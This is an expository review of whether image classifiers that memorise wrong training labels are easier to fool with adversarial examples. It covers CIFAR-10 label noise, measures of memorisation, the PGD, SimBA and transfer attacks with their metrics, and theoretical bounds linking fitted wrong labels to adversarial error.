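# Does memorising label noise make image classifiers more vulnerable to adversarial attacks?

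## Background: wrong labels, memorisation and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters on example images until the network's outputs match the images' labels. Some of those labels are wrong, and a large network trained for long enough will reproduce the wrong ones along with the rest. Someone can also often make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Since at least 2017, researchers have asked whether a classifier that has learned more wrong labels is also easier to fool in this way.

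### CIFAR-10 and its wrong labels

Much of the evidence comes from a single dataset, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Networks train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the other 10,000. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Treating each list as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions gives a distance between any two images.

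Label noise means wrong labels in a training set. CIFAR-10 has some, though little by the standards of the field. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, show mislabelled training images from both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Researchers have checked test sets more closely. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten standard test sets, then had five crowd workers review each flagged image. They confirmed errors in 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels and in 5.83% of the validation labels of ImageNet, a far larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

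Those figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels the algorithm passed over, and full relabelling finds more errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of ImageNet validation labels are wrong according to one human relabelling and 15.7% according to another. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 0.8%, where a label counts as wrong if the most common of about 50 human votes names a different class. Cheap labelling produces many more errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when crowd workers relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images to create CIFAR-10N, between 9.0% and 40.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on which of the workers' answers are used.

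### Noise levels

Experimenters usually add wrong labels themselves so that they know exactly which ones are wrong. The noise level is the share of training examples whose labels they change, and its meaning depends on how they change them.

One common recipe for label noise redraws the label uniformly from all the classes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used this recipe and called every redrawn label "corrupted". But with ten classes, a redrawn label matches the true class one time in ten, so redrawing 50% of the labels makes 45% of all labels wrong (0.5 × 9/10). *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives the general formula for the wrong share as ρ(N − 1)/N, where N is the number of classes and ρ is the share of labels redrawn. The other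 common recipe always flips the label to a different class, so every changed label is wrong.

| Share of labels changed | Wrong labels if redrawn from all ten classes | Wrong labels if flipped to another class |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

With only two classes the gap is wider: redrawing half the labels makes just a quarter of them wrong.

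Even heavy noise of this kind leaves a good deal to learn. Redrawing half the CIFAR-10 labels still leaves about 55% of the cat pictures labelled "cat", with about 5% in each of the nine other classes, so the true label is eleven times as common as any other. When the noise is applied to every label, the results depend heavily on whether labels are redrawn or flipped. When Baygorrea and Gomes redrew every MNIST label, their networks scored 10.1% on the test set, which is chance. When they flipped every label instead, test accuracy dropped to 0.5%. The flipped labels still carried information because each one named a class to which the image did not belong, and the networks had learned to avoid the true class.

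### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, close to chance, because the random labels were unrelated to the images. The same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

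The result ruled out an easy explanation of why networks do well on real data, that they can in effect express only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if this were true, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels, but their training error was not high. A network that does well on true labels could have memorised false ones just as completely.

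Memorisation here means fitting the wrong labels of the noisy subset, the training examples whose given label differs from the true one. Interpolation is the extreme case, in which the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Training runs often get close to interpolation without reaching it. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on MNIST with some of the labels flipped. After 200 epochs (passes through the training set), the networks had memorised 96 to 98% of the noisy subset, but none met the study's criterion for interpolation, 99.9% accuracy on the given labels. Pretraining does not prevent memorisation. Li and colleagues took a vision transformer and a convolutional network, both pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them further on labels with human or artificial noise. Within 40 epochs, the networks fitted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels.

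### Right labels first, wrong labels later

Networks trained on noisy labels tend to learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked well before the networks had fitted the training set, then declined as they fitted the noise. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped and tracked its predictions on the wrongly labelled images. The network at first predicted the true class for many of these images, but later switched to the wrong labels it had been given.

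Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on MNIST with 40% of the labels flipped. After five epochs, the networks predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the noisy subset and the wrong label for at most 3%. They had memorised half of the wrong labels by epoch 20 and 98% by epoch 200. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

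Liu and colleagues offer an explanation, which they prove for a linear classifier separating two clusters of points and extend informally to deep networks. Each training step adds up contributions from the examples, each weighted by the gap between the model's predicted probability and the label. At the start these gaps are all about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the step. As the model comes to predict the true classes, the gaps shrink towards zero for correctly labelled examples but grow for wrongly labelled ones, because the model gives those wrong labels less and less probability. Eventually the wrongly labelled examples dominate the sum, and a high-dimensional space has enough spare directions for the model to fit them all.

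Networks of different designs seem to learn structure before they memorise wrong labels. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tracked this shift in convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with both artificial label noise and human labelling mistakes. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the reverse order for arithmetic tasks, and for a small network on MNIST, when each update uses the entire training set. Image classifiers normally train on small batches instead.

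Noise level and memorisation are different quantities. Two networks trained on the same noisy data can fit very different numbers of wrong labels if one stops training earlier.

### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data perfectly but loses little accuracy on new data, contrary to what statistics textbooks long taught. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, where they worked out when this happens in linear models with more parameters than training examples. Of all the models that fit the data exactly, they studied the one with the smallest parameters. Its predictions are close to the best possible only if the data have far more directions of low variance than there are training examples. The fitted noise can then spread thinly over those directions. New data hardly vary along them,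 so the noise seldom affects a prediction, but an attacker can change an input in any direction, including these.

Memorising wrong labels makes deep networks less accurate on test images. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained a large network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, until it fitted every training label. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more training data did not remove the extra error. They call this tempered overfitting. In benign overfitting the harm vanishes as the training data grow, and in catastrophic overfitting the model ends up no better than guessing. Networks that they stopped training early were benign in this sense. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports a similar loss of accuracy in an 18-layer network trained on ten-class CIFAR-10 with 10 to 60% of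 labels flipped. The final network, which had fitted all its training labels, was less accurate than the same network partway through training, and the gap was clearer at higher noise levels. This complicates any test of vulnerability, because a network that has memorised many wrong labels also makes more mistakes on images that no attacker has altered.

### Adversarial examples and three kinds of attack

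An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a limit called the perturbation budget, so that the model misclassifies it. The budget is stated in a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The most common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8 lets an attack change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 443, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly.

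Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack uses the target's gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with each pixel value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. A query-based attack, such as SimBA, uses only the target's outputs and improves the perturbation through repeated queries. A transfer-based attack builds the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the target.

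Researchers often call both query-based and transfer-based attacks "black-box", but only query-based attacks can find weaknesses peculiar to the target model. A transfer-based attack uses a perturbation made on a surrogate model, so it works only where the two models share a weakness. They may well not share the effects of a memorised label, so a transfer-based attack could miss weaknesses that memorisation causes.

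### Why a fitted wrong label might help an attacker

Suppose a network has fitted a training picture of a cat that is wrongly labelled "dog". It then misclassifies that picture, and probably some of the images around it, because its output usually changes gradually from one image to the next. If another cat picture is within the perturbation budget of this misclassified region, an attacker can alter it to fool the network, even if the network classifies the original correctly. If enough wrong labels are scattered through the training set, a large share of new images might lie close to a mislabelled one. Test accuracy could still be high, because unaltered images may rarely fall inside the misclassified regions.

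The harm depends on how large those regions are and how close new images lie to them. Sanyal and colleagues describe an artificial classifier that gives the true answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. It interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label, yet an attacker can fool it only by turning a new image into an exact copy of a mislabelled one. If images lie far apart, as points in 3,072 dimensions can, very few new images will be close enough for a small perturbation to do this. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks behave at all like this.

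Arpit and colleagues found an early hint of a link. They trained networks on partly randomised datasets and measured the share of held-out images for which a change too small for a person to see altered the network's prediction. This share rose steeply as the networks went from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. However, they used it to measure how complex the learned function had become, and accuracy fell over the same epochs, so the result does not isolate the effect of the memorised labels.

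Later proofs support a link between fitting wrong labels and vulnerability to attack, as do experiments that add wrong labels to training sets. But a comparison of many CIFAR-10 models trained with the same level of label noise, which used a query-based attack, found no such link.

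## How memorisation and attack success are measured

Whether a study finds a link between memorised labels and vulnerability can depend on how it measures both. Researchers currently use at least three measures of memorisation, and an attack can look strong or weak depending on which images the study counts.

### Accuracy on the noisy subset

When experimenters have added the wrong labels themselves, they can count how many the trained network reproduces. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure memorisation this way, as accuracy on the noisy subset:

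M = (noisy-subset images for which the network predicts the given label) ÷ (all images in the noisy subset)

Accuracy on the whole training set doesn't measure how much label noise a network has memorised, because it combines correct and wrong labels. Suppose half the labels in CIFAR-10 are replaced with random ones, so that 45% are wrong. A network with a training accuracy of 77.5% could have fitted every correct label and half of the wrong ones, or 77.5% of each.

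Computing M requires the true labels, which nobody has for the training images of Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with labels taken from the accompanying text. Forouzesh and colleagues propose a substitute called susceptibility for such cases.

A network can also predict a wrong label without having memorised it. If many cat pictures carry the label "dog", a network that often confuses cats with dogs will agree with some of those labels by accident. Baygorrea and Gomes estimate how often this happens. For each image in the noisy subset, they find the share of all training images of the same true class that the network assigns to the given label. The average of these shares is the chance level, M_chance, and the corrected measure is

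κ = (M − M_chance) ÷ (1 − M_chance)

This equals 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when the network has fitted every wrong label.

The correction makes little difference for labels flipped uniformly to other classes. On MNIST, the chance level after one epoch was about 0.02 or less with up to 80% of labels flipped, and about 0.11 with every label flipped. It was higher for pair-flip noise, where each changed label becomes the next digit. With 40% of labels changed this way, M was 0.210 after one epoch and the chance level was 0.194, so κ was only 0.02. On average, the networks had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels before the end of the second epoch when judged by M, but took about seven epochs when judged by κ. Human labelling mistakes tend to fall between similar classes, so the correction probably matters more for them than for uniform noise.

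A network with a low M can still misclassify noisy examples. With 80% of labels flipped, Baygorrea and Gomes found that around epoch 16 the networks assigned 36% of the noisy subset to a class that was neither the true one nor the given one. They therefore also calculated how much information the predictions carry about the given label once the true class is known. This measure would be high even for a network that consistently mapped each wrong label to a fixed third class. In practice it added little, because it stayed close to the minimum already implied by the training accuracies.

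### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, ask a different question about each training example: would the network have predicted this label anyway? For example i, with image xᵢ and given label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose a cat picture is labelled "dog". If 98 of 100 networks trained with it predict "dog", and 3 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.95. An ordinary cat picture labelled "cat" scores close to 0, because networks can learn to predict its label from the other cat pictures. Subtracting the second probability corrects each example's score for how often networks would predict its label without training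 on it.

However, a correctly labelled picture of an odd-looking cat can also score close to 1. Feldman and Zhang found that the high-scoring images were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and unusual but valid examples. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so many of these memorised examples were useful. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a network has fitted many wrong labels.

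The score also takes a lot of computation. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a set of 50,000 images, even to estimate each score to within a standard deviation of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks could be used to score every image. The score describes a training procedure applied to a dataset, so it can't be calculated from a single trained network. Comparing a few hundred different networks by this score would mean repeating this process for each design and setting.

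Memorisation scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) uses 100 models, each trained on 80% of the data, and calculates scores from the training loss instead of the probability of a correct prediction. Its scores for rare examples average 2.41 and reach 80.38, whereas a score based on probabilities cannot exceed 1.

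### Random-label prediction heads

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure memorisation without adding wrong labels to the main task. They give every training image a second label, drawn once at random from 10,000 possibilities for CIFAR-100 or 100,000 for ImageNet. They then attach an extra layer, the "head", to the network's last internal representation and train it to predict the random label. The head's training signal does not reach the rest of the network, so the network learns only the real task. The head can succeed only if the representation keeps enough detail to tell individual images apart. It predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and 100% for a sufficiently wide convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100.

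The head's accuracy agrees with other measures of memorisation more closely for whole networks than for individual images. When Becker and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet with 10% label noise and applied three standard techniques for limiting overfitting, the head's accuracy generally fell along with accuracy on the noisy subset. For individual CIFAR-100 images, though, the correlation with Feldman and Zhang's scores was only 0.08. The head would detect two near-identical images with the same label if the network had stored both, but Becker and colleagues point out that each would get a low memorisation score, because either one is enough to predict the other's label.

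The head measures how much the network could memorise about individual images, which may differ from how many wrong labels it has fitted. M or κ is the closest match for testing whether wrong labels create weak spots.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "memorisation" more broadly still, for everything from fitting labels to language models repeating private text. It lists adversarial attacks among the risks "not obviously related to the memorization mechanism", but a judgement this broad is weak evidence about wrong labels in particular.

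### Projected gradient descent

To calculate the gradients for PGD, the attacker needs the complete target model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run PGD with an ℓ∞ budget ε. To attack an image x with true label y, the attacker does the following:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives y less probability, with respect to every pixel value.
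3. Move each pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from where it was in x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss and Π pulls the result back as in step 4.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2. One of their adversarially trained networks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single large gradient step, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and to 45.8% under twenty. All three attacks targeted the same network with the same budget, so the differences between them came entirely from how thoroughly the attacker searched. Any reported accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy under the best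 possible attack.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses fell in a narrow range. This suggests that a much better gradient-based attack is unlikely, though it cannot rule out rare perturbations that gradients do not lead to.

### SimBA

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, the query-based attack that Forouzesh and colleagues later ran on their CIFAR-10 models trained with noisy labels. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities, not just its predicted class.

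The attacker first chooses a set of orthogonal directions, meaning changes that do not overlap. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, which gives 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Query the model for the probability of the true class.
2. Pick an unused direction at random and add a small step s along it.
3. Query again, and keep the change if the probability of the true class has fallen.
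4. If it has not fallen, try subtracting the step instead. If that does not work either, drop the direction.
5. Repeat until some other class has the highest probability, or until the queries or directions run out.

Each update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. The method works because a step one way or the other along a random direction often lowers the true class's probability. For an ImageNet image, this was true of 73% of pixel directions and 98% of directions that were smooth, low-frequency patterns spread over the whole picture.

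SimBA limits both the number of queries and the distance between the original and perturbed images. Because its steps are orthogonal, T accepted steps of size s give a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of exactly s√T. With a step size of 0.2, 100 accepted steps give a distance of 2. Guo and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps of this size on ImageNet, for a distance of up to 20. Half of their attacks needed 944 queries or fewer. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still uses SimBA as a baseline, with the same bound on distance.

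*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) describes two variants of SimBA that also use a surrogate model. In SimBA+, the surrogate guides the choice of pixels, and SimBA++ alternates these queries with a transfer-based attack. The success rate of either variant therefore depends on the surrogate as well as on queries to the target model, while plain SimBA uses only the queries.

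### A basic transfer-based attack

The simplest transfer-based attack has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate model, usually on the same images as the target or on similar ones.
2. Run PGD on the surrogate to produce an altered image within the budget.
3. Give that image to the target and record whether it is misclassified.

The attacker needs only a rough idea of the target's design and training data. The budget means the same as in PGD, but the outcome now depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked the network described above with seven-step PGD perturbations from three sources:

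| Source of the perturbation | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The target's own gradients | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy of the target | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

With the last surrogate, the target looks almost immune to transferred perturbations. A transfer result therefore means little without details of how the surrogate was trained, including, for noisy-label models, whether it had the same wrong labels as the target.

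### Adversarial error and attack success rate

Once the attack has run, there are two common ways to report the result. Adversarial error covers all test images. For a classifier f and a budget ε, Sanyal and colleagues define it as

adversarial error = Pr[f(z) ≠ y for some z within ε of x]

The unaltered image counts as one of the possible z, so this measure includes every mistake the model makes without an attacker. With a budget of zero, it equals the test error. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, compare f(z) with the true class of x instead of its recorded label, which matters only where the test labels are wrong.

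The attack success rate usually leaves out images that the model already gets wrong:

attack success rate = Pr[f(z) ≠ y for some z within ε of x, given that f(x) = y]

Guo and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images for this reason, to avoid "artificially inflating the success rate".

Both formulas refer to every possible perturbation, while an experiment can count only the ones its attack finds, so measured values are lower limits. If C is the accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and R is the accuracy under attack, then the measured adversarial error is 1 − R and the measured success rate is (C − R) ÷ C. The two are linked by

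adversarial error = (1 − C) + C × attack success rate

They can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Consider a hypothetical pair:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | 19% | 15% |
| Adversarial error | 81% | 85% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 75% |

Model A classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 760 of those. Model B classifies 600 correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 450 of those. B has the higher adversarial error (85% against 81%), but 400 of its 850 errors were present before the attack. A has the higher attack success rate (80% against 75%), which counts only the images each model classified correctly before the attack.

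Adversarial error is the relevant measure for someone relying on a classifier under attack, since a wrong answer does damage whatever caused it. But a study of whether memorised labels make a model easier to attack needs to separate the errors caused by the attack from the model's ordinary mistakes.

This choice matters a great deal for models trained on noisy labels because their clean accuracy varies so widely. Forouzesh and colleagues report that GoogLeNet, one network design, reached 95.36% on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean labels and 58.35% when trained with half the labels redrawn. Even at that one noise level, when they sorted their models into four groups, the groups' average accuracies ranged from about 52% to 76%. If an attack overturned half of every model's correct predictions, adversarial error would be 62% for a model with 76% clean accuracy and 74% for a model with 52%. Since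 memorising wrong labels usually lowers clean accuracy, some correlation between memorisation and adversarial error is almost inevitable, even if attacks overturn the same share of correct predictions in every model.

Success rate can also make an inaccurate model look robust, because each model is attacked only on the images it classifies correctly. If a weak model gets 60% right, those are probably the easy images, which tend to lie further from the boundary between classes. Using only images that every model classifies correctly means they are all tested on the same set, although that set consists mostly of easy images. Low clean accuracy is not a reliable sign of memorisation either. In Forouzesh and colleagues' comparison, the models in the group that averaged 52% resisted memorisation but had also failed to learn much from the correct labels.

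Recent work mostly reports accuracy under attack alongside clean accuracy, so readers can calculate both measures. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that need no tuning. Becker and colleagues trained a version of their ImageNet transformer to make the random labels harder to predict, so that it would memorise less. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 16.6% to 18.0%, but its clean accuracy also rose, by about 1.5 points to 68.5%. The attack success rate therefore fell only from about 75% to 74%, and roughly a quarter of the gain under attack would have come from the better clean accuracy alone.

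### Other distortions

A perturbation budget that is too large or too small can hide a real difference in vulnerability between models. Becker and colleagues allowed changes of only 1/255 of the pixel range, and their ordinary model's accuracy still fell to 16.6%. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an undefended model may misclassify nearly every image, so two models could have 99% and 100% error even if they differ widely at smaller budgets. Reporting results at several budgets avoids this problem, as does reporting the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image.

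Query limits have a similar effect in SimBA. If the attacker has to stop after a fixed number of queries, a model whose probabilities fall slowly counts as robust, even if an adversarial example lies well within the distance budget. Average query counts can also mislead. A few images that take far more queries than the rest raise the average, and leaving out failed attacks makes a resistant model look easier to fool than it is.

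Attacks that rely on probabilities or losses are also sensitive to a model's confidence. If two networks classify every image identically, their adversarial errors are identical, even if one reports more extreme probabilities. But if the more confident network's output for the true class rounds to exactly 1, most of SimBA's small steps will produce no visible fall in that output, and the attack will discard them. PGD can stall for the same reason, because a loss that has rounded to zero gives no gradient to follow. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, can therefore change a measured success rate without changing the underlying weakness.

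Label noise changes a network's confidence. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs, average confidence on the training images was 0.96 after one epoch with clean labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, it was only about 0.61 even around epoch 6. Networks at different stages of memorisation may therefore differ in how easily an attack gets started, as well as in where they are vulnerable.

White-box attacks can also fail when the gradients point in unhelpful directions. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against single-step FGSM attacks with a large budget learned to withstand those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Lin studies this kind of failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, and attributes it to shortcuts in the network that make it only appear robust. SimBA avoids this problem because it uses no gradients.

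Two checks can show that a white-box attack is not working. The first is to compare PGD with a transfer-based attack that has the same budget. PGD has more information, so it should fool the target at least as often. If it does not, the gradients it uses are probably unreliable. The second check is to raise the budget. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing one class. If accuracy stays well above that level, the attack is not working.

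## Proofs that a classifier fitting wrong labels must be vulnerable

When a classifier fits a mislabelled training example, an attacker can exploit the error only on inputs close enough to that example. Several theorems prove that, with enough training examples, many inputs are this close to a mislabelled one. The theorems hold for every interpolating classifier, but for images they require far more training examples than is practical.

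*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that with any label noise, the misclassified points of an interpolating classifier, one that fits every training label, become dense as the training set grows without limit, so every region containing data, however small, eventually contains a misclassified point. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that these points can still have a total volume of zero. A random change to an input would then almost never produce one, and test accuracy wouldn't suffer, but a deliberate search could find one close by. The 2018 result doesn't establish how many training examples are needed before an attacker can rely on finding one within a given perturbation budget.

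### Small balls that each contain a wrong label

Sanyal and colleagues proved a version for finite training sets. Their Theorem 1 is for two classes, though it extends easily to more, and it describes the data in terms of balls. A ball of radius ρ is the set of all points within distance ρ of some centre. (In the ℓ∞ norm, this "ball" is a cube with sides of length 2ρ.) Suppose there are K balls with these properties:

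- Together they contain at least a share c₁ of the data.
- Each of them contains at least a share c₂/K.
- All the points in any one ball belong to the same true class.

Someone draws m training examples at random and flips each label with probability η, independently of the others. If

m ≥ (K ÷ (ηc₂)) × log(K ÷ δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ under a perturbation budget of 2ρ. The logarithm is the natural one, and δ is whatever small risk of failure one is willing to accept.

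A random training example lands in a given ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/K. The chance that none of the m examples does this is at most exp(−ηc₂m/K), which the condition on m makes no larger than δ/K. Summed over all K balls, this gives a chance of at most δ that any ball lacks a mislabelled example. When a new input falls in one of the balls, the mislabelled example there has the same true class as the input and lies within 2ρ of it. The classifier gets that example wrong because it has fitted the wrong label, so the attacker can succeed by turning the input into a copy of it.

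If 100 balls contain all the data in equal shares, 10% of labels are flipped and δ = 0.05, about 7,600 training examples are enough to force an adversarial error of 100%. This applies even to an artificial classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points and so makes essentially no errors on unaltered inputs.

Sanyal and colleagues give a simple case that meets the conditions: each class forms one compact cluster, and the clusters are far apart. Two balls then cover all the data, and with only 1% of labels flipped, about 740 examples are enough. But the attacker's budget must be as wide as a whole cluster, which is not a small change. For photographs, it would let the attacker turn any picture of a cat into any other.

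Theorem 1 makes two strong assumptions. The data must be spread fairly evenly over the balls, since a nearly empty ball may never receive a mislabelled example, and no ball can contain points from both classes. These assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because large balls are more likely to contain both classes, while small balls each hold less data, so many more are needed to cover it. There is no particular reason to think that a modest number of suitable balls exists for a dataset like CIFAR-10 at the perturbation sizes attackers normally use.

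### A theorem for any distribution of data

Paleka and Sanyal removed both assumptions. Their Theorem 2 starts from any region C that contains some of the data, and writes μ(C) for the share of the data it contains. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover C. It measures how spread out the region is compared with the attacker's budget ρ. If each label is again flipped with probability η, and

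m ≥ (8N ÷ (μ(C)η)) × log(2N ÷ δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 under a budget of ρ.

The argument goes like this:

1. Divide C into N cells, each lying inside one of the covering balls. Any two points in the same cell are then at most ρ apart.
2. Discard every cell that contains less than μ(C)/(2N) of the data. There are at most N of these cells, so they contain less than half of μ(C) between them, and the other cells contain at least half.
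3. In each remaining cell, keep only the points of the more common true class. They make up at least half of the cell, and so at least μ(C)/(4N) of all the data.
4. A random training example falls among the kept points of a given cell and receives a wrong label with probability at least ημ(C)/(4N). When m meets the condition, every remaining cell very probably contains such an example.
5. Each kept point is now within ρ of a misclassified point from its own true class, so an attacker can move it there. The kept points contain at least μ(C)/4 of the data.

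The proof avoids assuming an even spread by discarding sparse cells, and avoids assuming single-class balls by keeping only the majority class. Each change halves the bound, which gives the factor of one quarter in the theorem.

The table works out the bound for a few cases with δ = 0.05.

| Covering number N | Share of labels flipped (η) | Share of data in C | Training examples needed | Guaranteed adversarial error |
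|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100% | about 66,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | about 660,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% | about 850,000 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | about 9,600 | 12.5% |

In the top row, 8 × 100 ÷ 0.1 is 8,000 and the logarithm of 4,000 is about 8.3, so their product is roughly 66,000 examples. Theorem 1 needed only 7,600 examples to guarantee an error of 100% in a similar case, so doing without its assumptions greatly increases the number of examples required.

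The bottom row shows why the theorem lets C be any region. If half of the data lie in a small area that ten balls can cover, far fewer examples are enough to guarantee some vulnerability there, even if the rest of the data are widely scattered. In a later summary, Sanyal and Paleka describe the bound as adaptive because, for a training set of a given size, one can choose the region that gives the strongest guarantee.

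Both theorems assume interpolation, but their proofs use only the wrong labels that the classifier has fitted. If a network has memorised a random half of the noisy subset, the same argument works with η/2 in place of η, and the same guarantee of vulnerability requires about twice as many training examples. Real networks probably don't fit a random subset, since some wrong labels are harder to fit than others, and an attacker can't use a cell where the network has fitted none of them.

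The proof requires only one fitted wrong label per cell, and further ones in the same cell don't increase the guaranteed error. In the case with 66,000 examples, about 6,600 labels are wrong, an average of 66 per cell. A network that had memorised a random half of them would still have about 33 per cell, so its guaranteed error would be the same as if it had memorised them all. The theorems therefore support a link between fitting wrong labels and being vulnerable, but they don't imply that vulnerability keeps rising as more wrong labels are memorised.

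Random flipping also matters because it scatters wrong labels over every part of the data. If the mistakes bunched together, many cells could contain no wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal have separate theorems comparing kinds of noise.

### Why the guarantee does not reach image data

The covering number usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that Theorem 2 would need roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples for inputs of this size, while MNIST has 60,000.

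A number like that comes from counting the covering balls. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the balls are cubes with sides of 0.1. Ten fit along each of the 784 directions, so it takes 10⁷⁸⁴ to cover all possible images. Doubling the budget to 0.2 reduces the number to 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still unattainable.

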